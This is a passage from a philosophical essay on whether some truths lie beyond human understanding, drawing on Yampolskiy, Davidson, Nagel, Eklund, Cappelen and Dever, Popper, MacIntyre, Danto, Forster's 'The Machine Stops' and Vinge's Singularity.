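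Boudry and colleagues go further and ask believers in mysteries to prove that no combination of tools, including tools nobody has invented, would bring us any closer to an answer. Nobody could prove this, nor that some combination of tools will always work.

### Truths that take too long

Boudry and colleagues expect that if science does reach a limit, it will gradually slow down rather than stop abruptly, as each step takes more effort than the last. Max Planck, one of the founders of quantum theory, had already observed that every advance makes the next one harder and requires a finer division of labour.

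Even if Deutsch is right, some things could take too long for humans to understand. A proof of 1.2 billion steps would take a person 10,000 years to follow at one step a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year. A computer that checks a billion steps a second would finish in just over a second. Like reading the genome aloud, following the proof would be impractical for a human, but this doesn't contradict universality, because a human could follow any single step.

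We could divide the proof among 10,000 mathematicians and have each check one year's worth. They would then have good reason to believe the theorem, though none of them would have followed the whole proof. Boudry and colleagues call this kind of thing collective understanding, and say that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson. But the mathematicians might know that the theorem is true without anyone knowing why. They might learn why from a shorter proof or a good summary, if there is one.

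In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that a *superintelligence*, a mind much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, will sometimes make decisions that can't be summarised both accurately and simply enough for people to understand. He imagines a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many learned values called weights, that approves or rejects a loan based on a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that includes only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and could have changed the decision. Listing every weight would be accurate, but too complex to be useful.

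He supports this with an argument from data compression. There are 2^N strings of N zeros and ones but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten all of them without losing information. Likewise, he reasons, some decisions will have no accurate explanation shorter than the whole program that made them. This does not show whether anyone needs those decisions explained. The argument also assumes that explaining a decision means reproducing everything that led to it. In Yampolskiy's own example, the explanation for a chess computer giving up its queen is that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. A human can check those moves and see that the sacrifice was right without knowing how the computer found it. He also points out that people cannot explain how they recognise faces, so the standard he applies to the loan would make people incomprehensible to each other too.

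Yampolskiy also compares humans and superintelligences to weaker and stronger *automata*, which are idealised computing machines. The weakest kind, a finite automaton, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It cannot check in general whether a row of *a*'s is followed by equally many *b*'s, because it can only use its states to count the *a*'s. With a hundred states, it cannot distinguish some long rows of different lengths. A machine that also has a stack of notes, and can add or remove only the top one, can match the *b*'s against the *a*'s however many there are. It cannot check that equally many *c*'s follow as well, but a Turing machine can, because its tape is unlimited. Yampolskiy thinks that people will similarly be unable to follow some of a superintelligence's explanations.

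But the stronger machines owe their advantage to unlimited memory, which no superintelligence could have. Every physical computer is a finite automaton with a very large number of states, so the comparison is between a smaller finite machine and a larger one. A person with a pencil can match *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s until the paper runs out or she gives up. Yampolskiy concedes that, given infinite time, people are in the same class as the superintelligence, but says they will fail in practice. The comparison is therefore good evidence that some explanations will be out of reach in practice, but no evidence that any are beyond human understanding in principle.

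Two of his other arguments don't close this gap. He expects a barrier at concepts that would require an IQ above 250, because nobody has scored that high. But IQ tests rank people against one another and do not measure how hard a concept is. He also appeals to Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof. The theorem applies to any consistent system that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, so it would restrict a superintelligence as well.

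### If humans can be modified

Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn ask what a human mind can do given the way it now works. Deutsch's claim is about people, by which he means anyone who can create explanations, including suitably creative machines. So the two sides are partly answering different questions. Perhaps no brain of the present human kind could hold a certain theory, but our descendants, with implants or altered brains, will teach it in schools. Those who believe in a limit could then say they had been right about humans, and Deutsch could say that people had understood the theory.

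It is also unclear what counts as a modification. A notebook extends a mathematician's memory without changing her brain. An implant that stored the same notes would seem to differ from the notebook only in being more convenient. An implant that gave her a concept she could not otherwise have formed would be different, because her success would no longer show what an unmodified human can think. Only the second implant would help with McGinn's problem, because he holds that the difficulty lies in the type of problem, not its size. Enough speed and memory would be sufficient for the proof of 1.2 billion steps.

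If people change gradually, each generation might be able to explain itself to the one before, but we might not understand a distant generation's explanations. From the Dutch coast to the Austrian Alps, people in neighbouring villages have traditionally understood one another's dialects, yet a speaker from one end cannot understand a speaker from the other. A Dutch villager could still learn the Alpine dialect with a few years' effort. McGinn and Deutsch would disagree about whether an unmodified human could always learn a distant generation's concepts in the same way.

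## Whether a wholly untranslatable way of thinking makes sense

A scholar in 1500 meant something different by "planet" than astronomers do now. He followed Ptolemy, who used the word for the seven bodies that wander against the fixed stars: the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. After Copernicus published his theory in 1543, his followers came to use the word for the bodies that circle the Sun, which removed the Sun and the Moon from the list and added the Earth. The old and new categories share five members, but each also has members that the other lacks.

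The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used this example in his later essays to explain what he meant by calling two theories *incommensurable*. He had once written that scientists with different theories "live in different worlds", but he later narrowed this to a claim about vocabulary. Every theory sorts the world into kinds, and Kuhn held that two kinds in the same theory can overlap only if one contains the other, as "animal" contains "dog". The scholar therefore could not add Copernicus's kind "planet" to his vocabulary, because it would partly overlap with his own. His vocabulary also had no counterpart for the sentence "planets travel around the Sun". His "planets" included the Sun, so the sentence would imply that the Sun travels around itself.

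The gap in this example is narrow. The scholar could have said "whatever goes round the Sun", and he could have understood Copernicus well enough to disagree with him. People can also learn both vocabularies, as Kuhn stressed. A student of the history of astronomy can do so in an afternoon, and can then explain in modern English why Ptolemy's followers called the Sun a planet. So the Copernican claim was at most not yet expressible in 1500. Gäb (2020), in *Ineffability*, similarly distinguishes what is weakly ineffable, because a particular language has no sentence for it, from what is strongly ineffable, because a mind cannot form the concepts and so cannot create a sign for it. Kuhn's cases are all weakly ineffable, since he had to master both vocabularies to report them. If posthumans differed from us only as Copernicus differed from Ptolemy, we could easily recognise them as thinkers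 and, after some study, describe their thoughts.

### Davidson's argument

A *conceptual scheme* is the whole set of concepts a mind or community uses to describe the world. Kuhn's remark about different worlds suggests the stronger possibility that some scheme might be so unlike ours that we could translate none of it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that this idea makes no sense.

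Davidson assumes that people have different conceptual schemes only if their languages can't be translated into each other. He then asks what could justify calling something a language if we could translate none of it. One quick answer is that nothing could, because any evidence that we can't interpret some noises is also evidence that they are not speech. Davidson believes this but thinks it needs an argument, since otherwise it just makes translatability part of the definition of a language.

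Donald Davidson examines two common philosophical claims about conceptual schemes. The first is that a scheme organises the world, or our experience of it. But we can organise only something that has parts. Someone organising a closet arranges the shoes and shirts in it, and would be baffled if told to leave those alone and organise the closet itself. An alien language that organised the world would likewise have to pick out things in it. We might discover that one of its words grouped those things as no word of ours does, but only after translating many of the words around it. The same difficulty applies to experience, because its parts would have to be events such as losing a button or feeling warm, and a language that distinguished such events would be very like our own.

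The other common idea is that a scheme fits experience, or fits the evidence. Sentences and theories are what fit the evidence, and Davidson argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence, past, present and future, is simply true. An alien scheme would then be "largely true but not translatable". That makes sense only if we understand truth independently of translation, and he thinks we do not. He relies on a condition that Tarski set for theories of truth. A theory of truth for German, for example, must imply a statement like this for every German sentence: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The last three words translate the German, so we could not write any such statement for an untranslatable language.

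The weakest step in Davidson's argument is the link between truth and translation. If we cannot meet Tarski's condition for some language, we may only lack a theory of truth for it, and its sentences could still be true or false. People can also believe that a sentence is true without being able to translate it, as when a tourist in Bilbao trusts her guide that a Basque sign is accurate before anyone tells her what it means. Davidson could answer that somebody can translate the Basque, so the example does not separate truth from translation altogether. But if it is enough that somebody can translate a sentence, the translator could be another posthuman, and we might still understand nothing.

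Davidson also considers partial failure, where we can translate some of a language but not the rest. Suppose you and a friend watch a ketch sail past and she says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. Either your friend has misjudged the position of the mast or she uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If her eyesight is good and she has a clear view, the second is more likely. You can work this out only because you assume that she is right about most other things. We cannot even begin to interpret a stranger whose language we do not know at all unless we assume that most of what he accepts as true is true. Davidson calls this assumption *charity* and says that it is forced on us.

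We can therefore recognize differences only against a background of agreement, and Davidson thinks that no evidence could force us to attribute a difference to concepts rather than beliefs. When the scholar said that the Sun is a planet, we could say that he had a false belief about planets or a true belief about wandering bodies. Davidson concludes that interpreters who work in this way could never discover that someone else's concepts or beliefs were radically unlike their own. He does not conclude that all speakers share one scheme, because if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it also makes no sense to say that they are the same.

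One objection to Davidson is that languages could form a chain, like the dialects between the Dutch coast and the Alps, in which neighbours can translate each other but the two ends can't. In his example, we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He replies that we would have only the Saturnian's word that he was translating, and we would start to wonder whether we had understood him. But suppose the Saturnian has warned us of forty storms and all forty have come. It would be odd to trust our translation of everything he says about storms and doubt it only when he mentions Plutonian. The doubt would be even odder if the chain were made of human generations, because the first translators would be our own children.

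Davidson also says he will neglect possible asymmetries. The snail comparison is about an asymmetry, because posthumans might be able to translate everything we say while we could translate little of what they say to one another.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel replies to Davidson by imagining people whose mental age never rises above nine. They have a language and can talk to ordinary adults, but they will never understand general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. If one of them discovered Davidson's argument and concluded that it makes no sense to speak of truths his people could never express, he would be wrong, because general relativity would be such a truth. He would still be wrong if there were no ordinary adults, because gravity would work the same way. Nagel sees no reason why we could not be in a similar position.

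A Davidsonian can answer that this is only a partial failure of translation. We can translate everything the nine-year-olds say, and they can understand much of what we say about food, weather and friends. This overlap lets us identify what they are missing. The example therefore does not show that the idea of a wholly untranslatable scheme makes sense. That answer is correct, but the nine-year-olds miss most of physics, so a partial failure could still cover much of what matters about posthumans.

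The example also counts against what Davidson says about partial failure. An adult could tell the nine-year-olds, in words they know, that clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second a day compared with clocks on the ground, for a reason they won't be able to follow. The children could check the clocks. If adults made many such predictions and all of them came true, the children would have good reason to believe that adults had concepts they lacked, even though they couldn't translate the sentences that used those concepts.

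Posthumans who talked to us could give us the same kind of evidence. We would recognise them as thinkers from the part of their language that we shared. We could also describe what they predicted and built, though not always the thoughts that led them to it. Nagel stipulates that the nine-year-olds have a fixed limit, so his example does not show that we have one, and Deutsch would say that we do not.

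### Hofweber's idealism

Hofweber produced four arguments that some facts are beyond us, but came to think that none are. He says the four arguments depend on an assumption almost everyone makes, that when we talk about facts we are talking about a collection of things that exists independently of our language. His argument from language rejects this assumption by treating "every fact" as shorthand for an endless string of our own sentences.

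Hofweber calls the resulting view *conceptual idealism*. On this view, what anyone can truly say or think about reality depends, in a certain sense, on us. He distinguishes it from *ontological idealism*, the view that what exists depends on minds, which he rejects because there would have been electrons even if there had never been any people. The word "overseas" is a rough comparison. It covers different places when said in Dover than when said in Calais, but using the word doesn't change the places themselves. In the same way, our language settles what "every fact" covers without creating the electrons.

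Conceptual idealism removes the coincidence that had troubled Hofweber, because if "every fact" covers only what our sentences can state, it is no accident that our thoughts match the facts. It also rules out aliens who know facts we cannot state, and so rules out the conclusion he drew from the honeybee. He calls his reasons for giving up the usual assumption good but not conclusive.

The main objection is that Nagel's nine-year-olds, like the people with no word for "because", could use the same argument and still be unable to understand general relativity. A defender of Hofweber can answer that we can truly say that they miss some facts, whereas nobody speaking our language could truly say this of us. But a posthuman language might contain a true sentence that sounds like "humans miss some facts", and it would then be little comfort that the English sentence is false.

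The defender may object that this brings back the old assumption by supposing that the posthuman sentence states some further fact. We can avoid the objection by describing only behaviour. Suppose posthumans exchange signals, rely on them to build working machines, and spend years trying and failing to teach us to use the signals. Conceptual idealism does not rule this out. It implies only that the signals either state no facts or state facts that we could in principle state too. We would have good reason to regard the posthumans as thinkers, but in practice we could not describe their thoughts.

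### Languages with a different structure

Hofweber's most interesting candidates for facts beyond us were facts whose form human sentences lack. In his book *Alien Structure* (2024), the Uppsala philosopher Matti Eklund asks whether there could be languages with such forms. In *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Eklund (2024) calls a language *alien* relative to ours if its meanings have additional structure, such as new categories of expression or new ways of combining them. Having words for more things is not enough. His book begins with a story that Mahant (2025) retells in a review also titled *Alien Structure*. An explorer finds a community as advanced in science and technology as we are, whose language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives. When the explorer teaches them our language, they find it incredible that reality could contain what our sentences need in order to be true.

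It is hard to give an example of a wholly untranslatable language, because most candidates turn out to work like familiar ones. Take a language whose sentences consist only of names, such as "Socrates Plato". Eklund points out in *AI and Alien Languages* that its speakers might put two names side by side to say that the first person is identical to the second. "Socrates Plato" would then mean that Socrates is Plato, which is a false but ordinary claim.

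The philosopher Agustín Rayo has described a stranger language, in which each string of symbols corresponds to a set of possible situations, although no symbol names a thing or ascribes a property. Eklund compares the strings to coordinates. Two map coordinates together fix a place, but neither number names anything there. If we knew which situations a string covered, we could often translate the whole string into English, even though its parts matched nothing in an English sentence. A language could therefore pass Davidson's test of translation and still be built quite differently from ours. Eklund is unsure whether Rayo's language is really alien. The answer may depend on how its users think, since only their writing would be unusual if they thought "Socrates is bald" and then wrote down the matching string.

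Eklund is confident that alien languages are possible because he sees no convincing argument against them, not because he has examples. Davidson, for instance, later wrote that we do not understand how any sentence works unless we understand predication, which attaches a property to an object. Eklund replies that Davidson had considered only familiar languages. That reply is fair, but the lack of a convincing argument against alien languages only stops us from assuming that posthumans won't have one, and gives us no reason to expect that they will.

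Mahant argues that if an odd-looking sentence can express a familiar thought, we can also imagine beings who utter the same English sentences as we do but mean something we could never mean. To detect this in practice, we would need to know how their sentences are connected to their thoughts, which may require studying their conventions and their minds. So we might recognise posthumans as thinkers and chat with them every day without noticing that we had misunderstood them.

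### When the alien is a machine

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that artificial intelligence could produce such misunderstandings. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), they observe that philosophers who wrote about translating unknown languages usually expected the meanings to turn out to be familiar ones in "alien garb".

They offer some stranger possibilities. In one, people in a community have begun to die younger, and nobody knows why. A program searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records, and identifies a crucial factor. The examples it gives of this factor are some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. Perhaps no word or phrase of ours groups these things together.

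Eklund considers this a mild case. He compares it to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to green things observed before a certain future date and to blue things not observed before then. "Grue" groups things oddly, but it still only ascribes a property to them. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a program that keeps redesigning its own way of drawing maps, mixing space, time and politics, until nobody could tell that the results were maps. They suggest that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, might have produced English sentences whose contents, if they had any, were not the kind of thing that can be true or false. Eklund adds that if such systems process language very differently from us, we have no reason to assume that a language they developed on their own would have the structure of a human one. He stresses that this is speculation.

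Cappelen and Dever have two replies to Davidson. The first is that we could recognise an activity as intelligent and still lack concepts for the distinctions behind it. Suppose aliens sort stones into three heaps. Different aliens put the same stones on the same heaps without consulting one another, and the arches they build from the middle heap never fall down. We would conclude that they had a concept for those stones, even if we never discovered what the stones had in common. Davidson could accept this much, because we and the aliens would both be picking out stones.

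Their second, more fundamental reply is that to interpret a speaker in Davidson's way, we have to treat the speaker as having beliefs and desires, or at least as acting rationally. An AI system might have nothing like desires, and only something loosely like beliefs, in which case we could not apply Davidson's principle of charity to it.

If an alien mind doesn't mean things in the way we do, we need some other reason to think that its outputs mean anything. Cappelen and Dever imagine a man called Alex who insists that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs, intentions or conventions, Alex answers that rocks mean things in their own way, which depends on where their quartz crystals are. Nobody should accept this, and Cappelen and Dever explain why by comparing meaning to a recession. People who barter and have no banks or wages could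 still have a recession if they began to exchange fewer goods. But everybody needing a haircut could not be a recession, because a recession is a kind of slowdown in an economy. Similarly, a state of an alien mind could count as a thought if it did the sort of things that thoughts do, such as guiding the alien's actions in a way that we can judge to be more or less rational.

By this standard, we could recognise posthumans as thinkers without translating a word they said, as long as we could see some of this work being done. If we could see none of it, we would have no more reason to think they were talking than Alex has to think his rock is. We might then be surrounded by thinkers without recognising them, as the snail knows the router only as a warm place.

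Cappelen and Dever suggest describing what such beings think by looking for something in our own language that corresponds to an alien content without being the same. They call this *bridging*. For example, someone who says "ouch" expresses pain rather than reporting it, but a listener who takes her to mean "I am in pain" will respond sensibly. Similarly, a description of a painting can convey some but not all of what the painting shows.

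The alternative is to adopt the alien content as our own. We could stipulate that a new word, "gloobish", means "has the feature the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". That is easy, but it lets us say nothing new, and it is no better than repeating the word "wallereanesfsa" after Hofweber's alien. We would want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself. People often borrow words in this way from experts who know more than they do, but Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether we could borrow them from a machine, which may not know anything in our sense.

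They nevertheless conclude that we could find ways to communicate with AI systems whose contents are alien. One reason for hope is that people build these systems for human purposes, so we know something about what the outputs are for before we understand them. We know that the program that picks out the birds and the patients was built to find whatever shortens lives. Posthumans would start with a similar connection to us, as our descendants or creations, but they need not keep pursuing the questions that interest us. If they grouped the patients with the birds for some purpose of their own, we might learn to use "gloobish" correctly and still have no idea why anyone would want the word.

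## Why a new concept cannot be predicted before someone has it

Someone who wants to know what "gloobish" means can at least study the machine that flashes the red light. If no mind has formed a concept yet, there is nothing to study, and several philosophers have argued that nobody can predict what the concept will be.

The best-known argument comes from the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper. He was attacking what he called *historicism*, the belief that history follows laws from which we can work out its future course, as Marx thought he could work out that capitalism would give way to socialism. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper had the main arguments of *The Poverty of Historicism* by 1935, but thought they showed only that historicism was a fruitless method. In a preface of 1957 he claimed to have refuted it by logic alone. The refutation is short:

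1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the content of a future discovery, because anyone who could would already have made it.
3. So nobody can predict the part of history that depends on future discoveries.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus relied on the science of his day and could not have allowed for later discoveries about growing food, such as how to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. McDonough adds that a prediction can itself be new knowledge that changes the outcome. For example, capitalists could read Marx and change their ways to avoid the revolution he predicted.

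Popper meant to rule out predictions of whole epochs, not all social prediction. He allowed that an economist can say what will happen under certain conditions, for example after a particular tax cut.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. Similarly, a professor can't conclude that his students will fail some exam questions just because they can't know answers they don't know, since the exam may contain no such questions. Popper can accept this, since his claim was about what follows *if* knowledge grows. Our reason to expect it to grow is that people have kept discovering things nobody foresaw. That is very good evidence, but it makes the conclusion an inference from experience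 and not a result of strict logic.

In *The Open Universe* (1982), Popper defends a more general claim, that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can foresee all of its own future knowledge. Suppose that at eleven o'clock a machine tries to predict everything it will know at noon. It has to describe its present state completely, and then everything it will do in the next hour, including making this prediction. Describing its present state takes time, so the machine is already behind when it starts predicting the first minute. A faster machine would have the same problem, because it would also do more in the hour.

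A second machine observing the first might predict its results. But the second machine would then have those results first, and it could not predict its own. The argument still allows the first machine to make partial predictions. If it is calculating π, it can predict at eleven that it will have calculated another million digits by noon, but it cannot yet predict what they will be.

### MacIntyre's wheel

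Popper's second step does not hold for every discovery. In 1900 any mathematician could have stated Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, and bet that somebody would prove it within a century. She would have predicted what Wiles established without having his proof, because she could state the theorem even though she had no way of knowing it was true. But if a discovery consists in a new concept, nobody can state it before someone has that concept.

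The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates this in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example from Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then realises with dismay that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. To predict an invention, a person has to say what it is, and whoever first says what a wheel is has invented it.

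MacIntyre restricts the argument to *radically* new concepts, because people have often predicted inventions. Jules Verne wrote about flying machines, and so, in a way, did whoever made up the story of Icarus. MacIntyre answers that anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two concepts to imagine a flying machine. He also counts only predictions made for good reasons, which excludes those of a fiction writer or village prophetess who merely happens to be right.

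The wheel is probably not radically new by this standard. People who had rolled a log and bored a hole in a piece of wood could combine those ideas too, which is presumably why the man in the dialogue can describe a wheel in a few sentences. Inflation targeting is a better example because the scholar of 1500 lacked several of the concepts it depends on, though a teacher could have explained them one at a time. A radically new concept may therefore differ from a new one only in how many steps separate it from the concepts people already have.

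MacIntyre applies the argument well beyond technology. Nobody could have predicted the first Athenian tragedies, or Luther's doctrine that faith alone makes a person righteous before God, without first working out what was new in them. He also stresses that unpredictable innovations can still be explained. Historians can often show afterwards why an idea arose when it did.

MacIntyre is less convincing when he tries to prove that the future of mathematics is unpredictable. He imagines a program that picks out some of the unproved formulas that somebody will prove within ten years. The logician Alonzo Church had shown that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every formula of arithmetic, whether it has a proof, and MacIntyre infers that nobody could ever write the program. But the program has to identify only some formulas, so Church's theorem does not rule it out. Mathematicians can write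 only so many pages in ten years, so a fast enough program could in principle check every possible proof up to that length. It would predict their theorems by proving them first, so Popper's point would still hold.

### Descriptions that come later

Some descriptions of the present also become available only later. The American philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an *Ideal Chronicler*, who knows everything that happens as it happens, even in other people's minds, and immediately writes it down. On 23 May 1618, Protestant nobles in Prague threw three imperial officials out of a castle window. The Chronicler would record who pushed whom and what each person was thinking. But he could not write "The Thirty Years War began today", because he does not know the future. Danto called this kind of sentence, which describes an event by referring to later events, a *narrative sentence*. The Chronicler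 would likewise record Isaac Newton's birth without knowing what Newton would go on to do.

A historian can now truly say that the Thirty Years' War began in 1618, but it is less clear that this was already true in 1618. As *What did Danto show?* explains, Danto held that the future was not yet settled, so anyone who announced the start of a thirty years' war that year would have said something neither true nor false. People who think there is already a fact about what will happen would say the announcement was true but that nobody could have known it. On both views, the Chronicler's complete record of the day the war began leaves out what historians now find most important about it.

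*What Did Danto Show?* distinguishes two reasons why we may be unable to describe something until later. The first is that the facts are still open. When a population of animals splits in two, nobody can say whether a new species has begun, because that depends on what becomes of the descendants. The second, which the philosopher Louis Mink pointed out in response to Danto, is that people may lack the concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent many hours looking for fossils among the rocks of Cwm Idwal, in north Wales. They were surrounded by scratched rocks, perched boulders and ridges of debris, but neither noticed these traces of a glacier. Darwin later thought the evidence was as plain as the remains of a burnt-down house. Similarly, some old astronomical photographs turn out to include black holes, a concept the people who took them did not have.

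*What did Danto show?* lists the Thirty Years War under both reasons, but the war does not seem to require a new concept. Everyone in Prague already knew what a war was, so a pessimist could have guessed that the fighting would last thirty years. Like the election of Charles V, the war could have been described in advance but not predicted. The photographs are a better example of a missing concept, because someone could have measured the position and brightness of every speck on the plate without being able to say what one of them was.

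Something that happened this year may likewise turn out to matter mainly as the start of a development for which nobody yet has a concept, and collecting more facts about it would not by itself tell us so. *What did Danto show?* argues that this is no reason to stop investigating, since people usually arrive at new concepts by investigating with the old ones. The passage of time also lets later people describe events in ways that people at the time could not. A historian knows that the Thirty Years' War began in Prague, for example, because she lives after it ended. *Danto's Dialectic* reads Danto as arguing that what sceptics regard as barriers to historical knowledge are what make such knowledge possible.

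### What can still be predicted

Popper and MacIntyre show that we cannot predict the content of a discovery, but we may still be able to predict that there will be one. The man in the Stone Age could have predicted, without inventing anything, that somebody would find an easier way to move a tree trunk within ten years.

*Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) lists inventions that several people made independently. Five people came up with the electric telegraph, including Samuel Morse and Charles Wheatstone, and three discovered logarithms. If so many people reach an idea separately, its arrival probably doesn't depend on one person's luck, and someone who knew the field well might have had good reason to think it was close. But Kelly chose cases in which the idea arrived, and the list doesn't show how often anyone recognized that an idea was close.

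People can also say what need a discovery will meet. In the early twentieth century the German physician Paul Ehrlich was looking for a "magic bullet", a chemical that would kill the microbes in a patient without harming the patient. He could describe what penicillin would do, about twenty years before Alexander Fleming noticed the mould that makes it. Sometimes people can also say what a discovery will not do, because some limits hold whatever anyone invents. For instance, no future engine will give out more energy than it takes in.

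This weakens Popper's conclusion about history. Mises Wire points out that even if we cannot know all the important developments to come, we may know some, possibly including the end of capitalism. Popper could reply that a discovery might always upset a prediction, as happened with Malthus. But he would have to show this for each prediction separately, because discoveries can overcome some limits, such as the size of a harvest, but not others, such as the conservation of energy.

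### Forster's Machine

*The Machine Stops* (E. M. Forster, 1909) describes people who live alone in underground rooms and do nearly everything through a worldwide Machine. Vashti knows several thousand people but rarely meets any of them in person. She talks to her son on the other side of the Earth through a round plate that shows his face, and she is annoyed that it takes fifteen seconds to light up. She can touch a knob to stop anyone else from reaching her, and when she lets calls through again after three minutes, she gets all the waiting questions at once. She gives a ten-minute lecture on Australian music from her armchair, and her audience listens from theirs. The plate cannot show subtle expressions, but people have long accepted it as "good enough".

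Roberts (2014), in *A Short Story For Saturday*, reports that the technologist Jaron Lanier called Forster's story a "preternatural oracle of internet culture". The story deserves the praise for its description of video calls, unread messages and online lectures, and of how people might feel about them. Forster could write it because none of this required a radically new concept. The telephone was more than thirty years old, and subscribers in London had been able to listen to plays and church services over one since the 1890s, so he could imagine a similar service with a picture added and available to everybody.

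He had much less idea of what makes the internet possible. Vashti looks up which button to press in a printed Book of the Machine, published by a Central Committee, and finds the air-ship times on page 1367. Her son can send things by pneumatic post, which blows containers through tubes. Near the end, in the part HiLobrow reprints as *The Machine Stops (10)*, the central power station in France is failing and thousands of people die with it. The story has no programs, meaning instructions that people can change to give a machine a new task without rebuilding it. It also has no network like the one engineers worked out in the 1960s, which splits a message into many small addressed pieces that can take another route if part of the network fails.

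*The Machine Stops*, a literary site's essay on Forster's story of the same name, notes that Forster never explains how the technology works. If MacIntyre is right, Forster could say what the plate was for without such an explanation, because he needed only to know what people want from one another. But he would have had to invent a worldwide network of such plates to explain correctly how it could run without a centre.

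"Forster anticipated the internet" is also a narrative sentence, which nobody could have used in 1909. Readers at the time could not tell which parts of the story would come true. In the same story, the surface of the Earth is dead, children grow up in public nurseries, and people rarely travel because Peking has become just like Shrewsbury. We remember the story because parts of it came true, so this one example is weak evidence of how often such forecasts succeed.

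### Not yet expressible

Popper's argument about knowledge applies even to discoveries that anyone could state beforehand, and for those it shows at most that we can describe the future but not predict it. MacIntyre's argument goes further and shows that, if people keep forming new concepts as they always have, there is part of the future we cannot yet express. It does not establish how large that part is.

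Neither argument supports the claim that some of the future is beyond human grasp, because both apply to every mind that learns. A posthuman, like us, could not state today a concept that it will first form next year, so the arguments do not show any difference between posthuman minds and ours. A concept that no human could ever learn would be unpredictable, but so was every concept that humans have learned, and we therefore cannot tell from unpredictability which kind to expect.

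Someone who has a new concept may still be able to explain it to people who lack it. An engineer from the 1960s could have explained the network to Forster by comparing it to the post. The sender cuts a long letter into twenty postcards, numbers them, writes the address on each, and posts them in different towns. They will arrive in the wrong order, and if one goes missing the reader can ask for it again. In MacIntyre's Stone Age conversation, the listener has never heard of a wheel, so he asks what one is and understands after a few sentences.

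## Predicting minds more intelligent than the forecaster

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments would hold even if nobody ever became more intelligent than people are now. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, doubted forecasts for a different reason, that minds greater than the forecaster's would soon be running the world. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he expected such minds to come from intelligent computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

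Vinge compares the arrival of minds more intelligent than ours to the rise of humans. Animals often adapt to problems only as fast as natural selection works, over many generations. Humans can try out a plan in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thinks minds that could run such trials even faster would make the world as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He also thinks they could create even more intelligent minds in even less time. He calls this change the Singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded". For example, an economist's model of wage bargaining describes what humans do, so it might be useless once humans no longer made the important decisions.

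Vinge cited his fellow science-fiction writers as evidence that people had begun to notice this. Those who tried to work out in detail what technology would do felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to posthumans. In a 1983 magazine column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, he said that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

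A novelist needs to predict much more than a forecaster does. To write a convincing scene between two posthumans, she has to supply their plans, jokes and quarrels, and she can't write a plan cleverer than any she can think of. A forecaster may only want to know whether there will still be people in Portugal. The novelist would therefore reach her limit before the forecaster does, so her difficulty is weak evidence that the forecaster has reached a limit too.

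How much we can predict also depends on what makes the new minds superior. Vinge calls a mind *weakly superhuman* if it is like a human mind but faster. At a million times our speed, it would do about 19,000 years of thinking in one of our weeks. We could never keep up, but it would have only the kinds of thoughts that we could have. A *strongly superhuman* mind would be better in some way that extra speed could not produce. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. This repeats the argument from simpler animals, and the same objection about language applies.

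Vinge says strong superhumanity is hard to describe precisely, but he expects such minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem they are working on. A reader can understand this description without being able to guess what the minds would talk about.

### The black hole

Vinge's essay compares the Singularity to the shock wave in a fast-moving gas, which draws closer as the speed increases. Many people believe the comparison is to the event horizon of a black hole, the surface from inside which no light or other signal can escape, but the essay mentions neither black holes nor event horizons, as a commenter on *FAI FAQ draft* noticed. The "event horizon" label probably comes from later writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about artificial intelligence, divided ideas about the Singularity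 into three schools, and a page on LessWrong, a forum he founded, names Vinge as the representative of the "Event Horizon" school.

Ten years earlier, in the 1983 column, Vinge had called the coming transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Physicists can calculate what happens to an object that crosses a black hole's horizon, although nobody outside will ever see it, but their equations break down at the centre. The centre therefore fits Vinge's main claim, that our theories would fail, while the horizon would better fit the claim that no news from posthumans could ever reach us.

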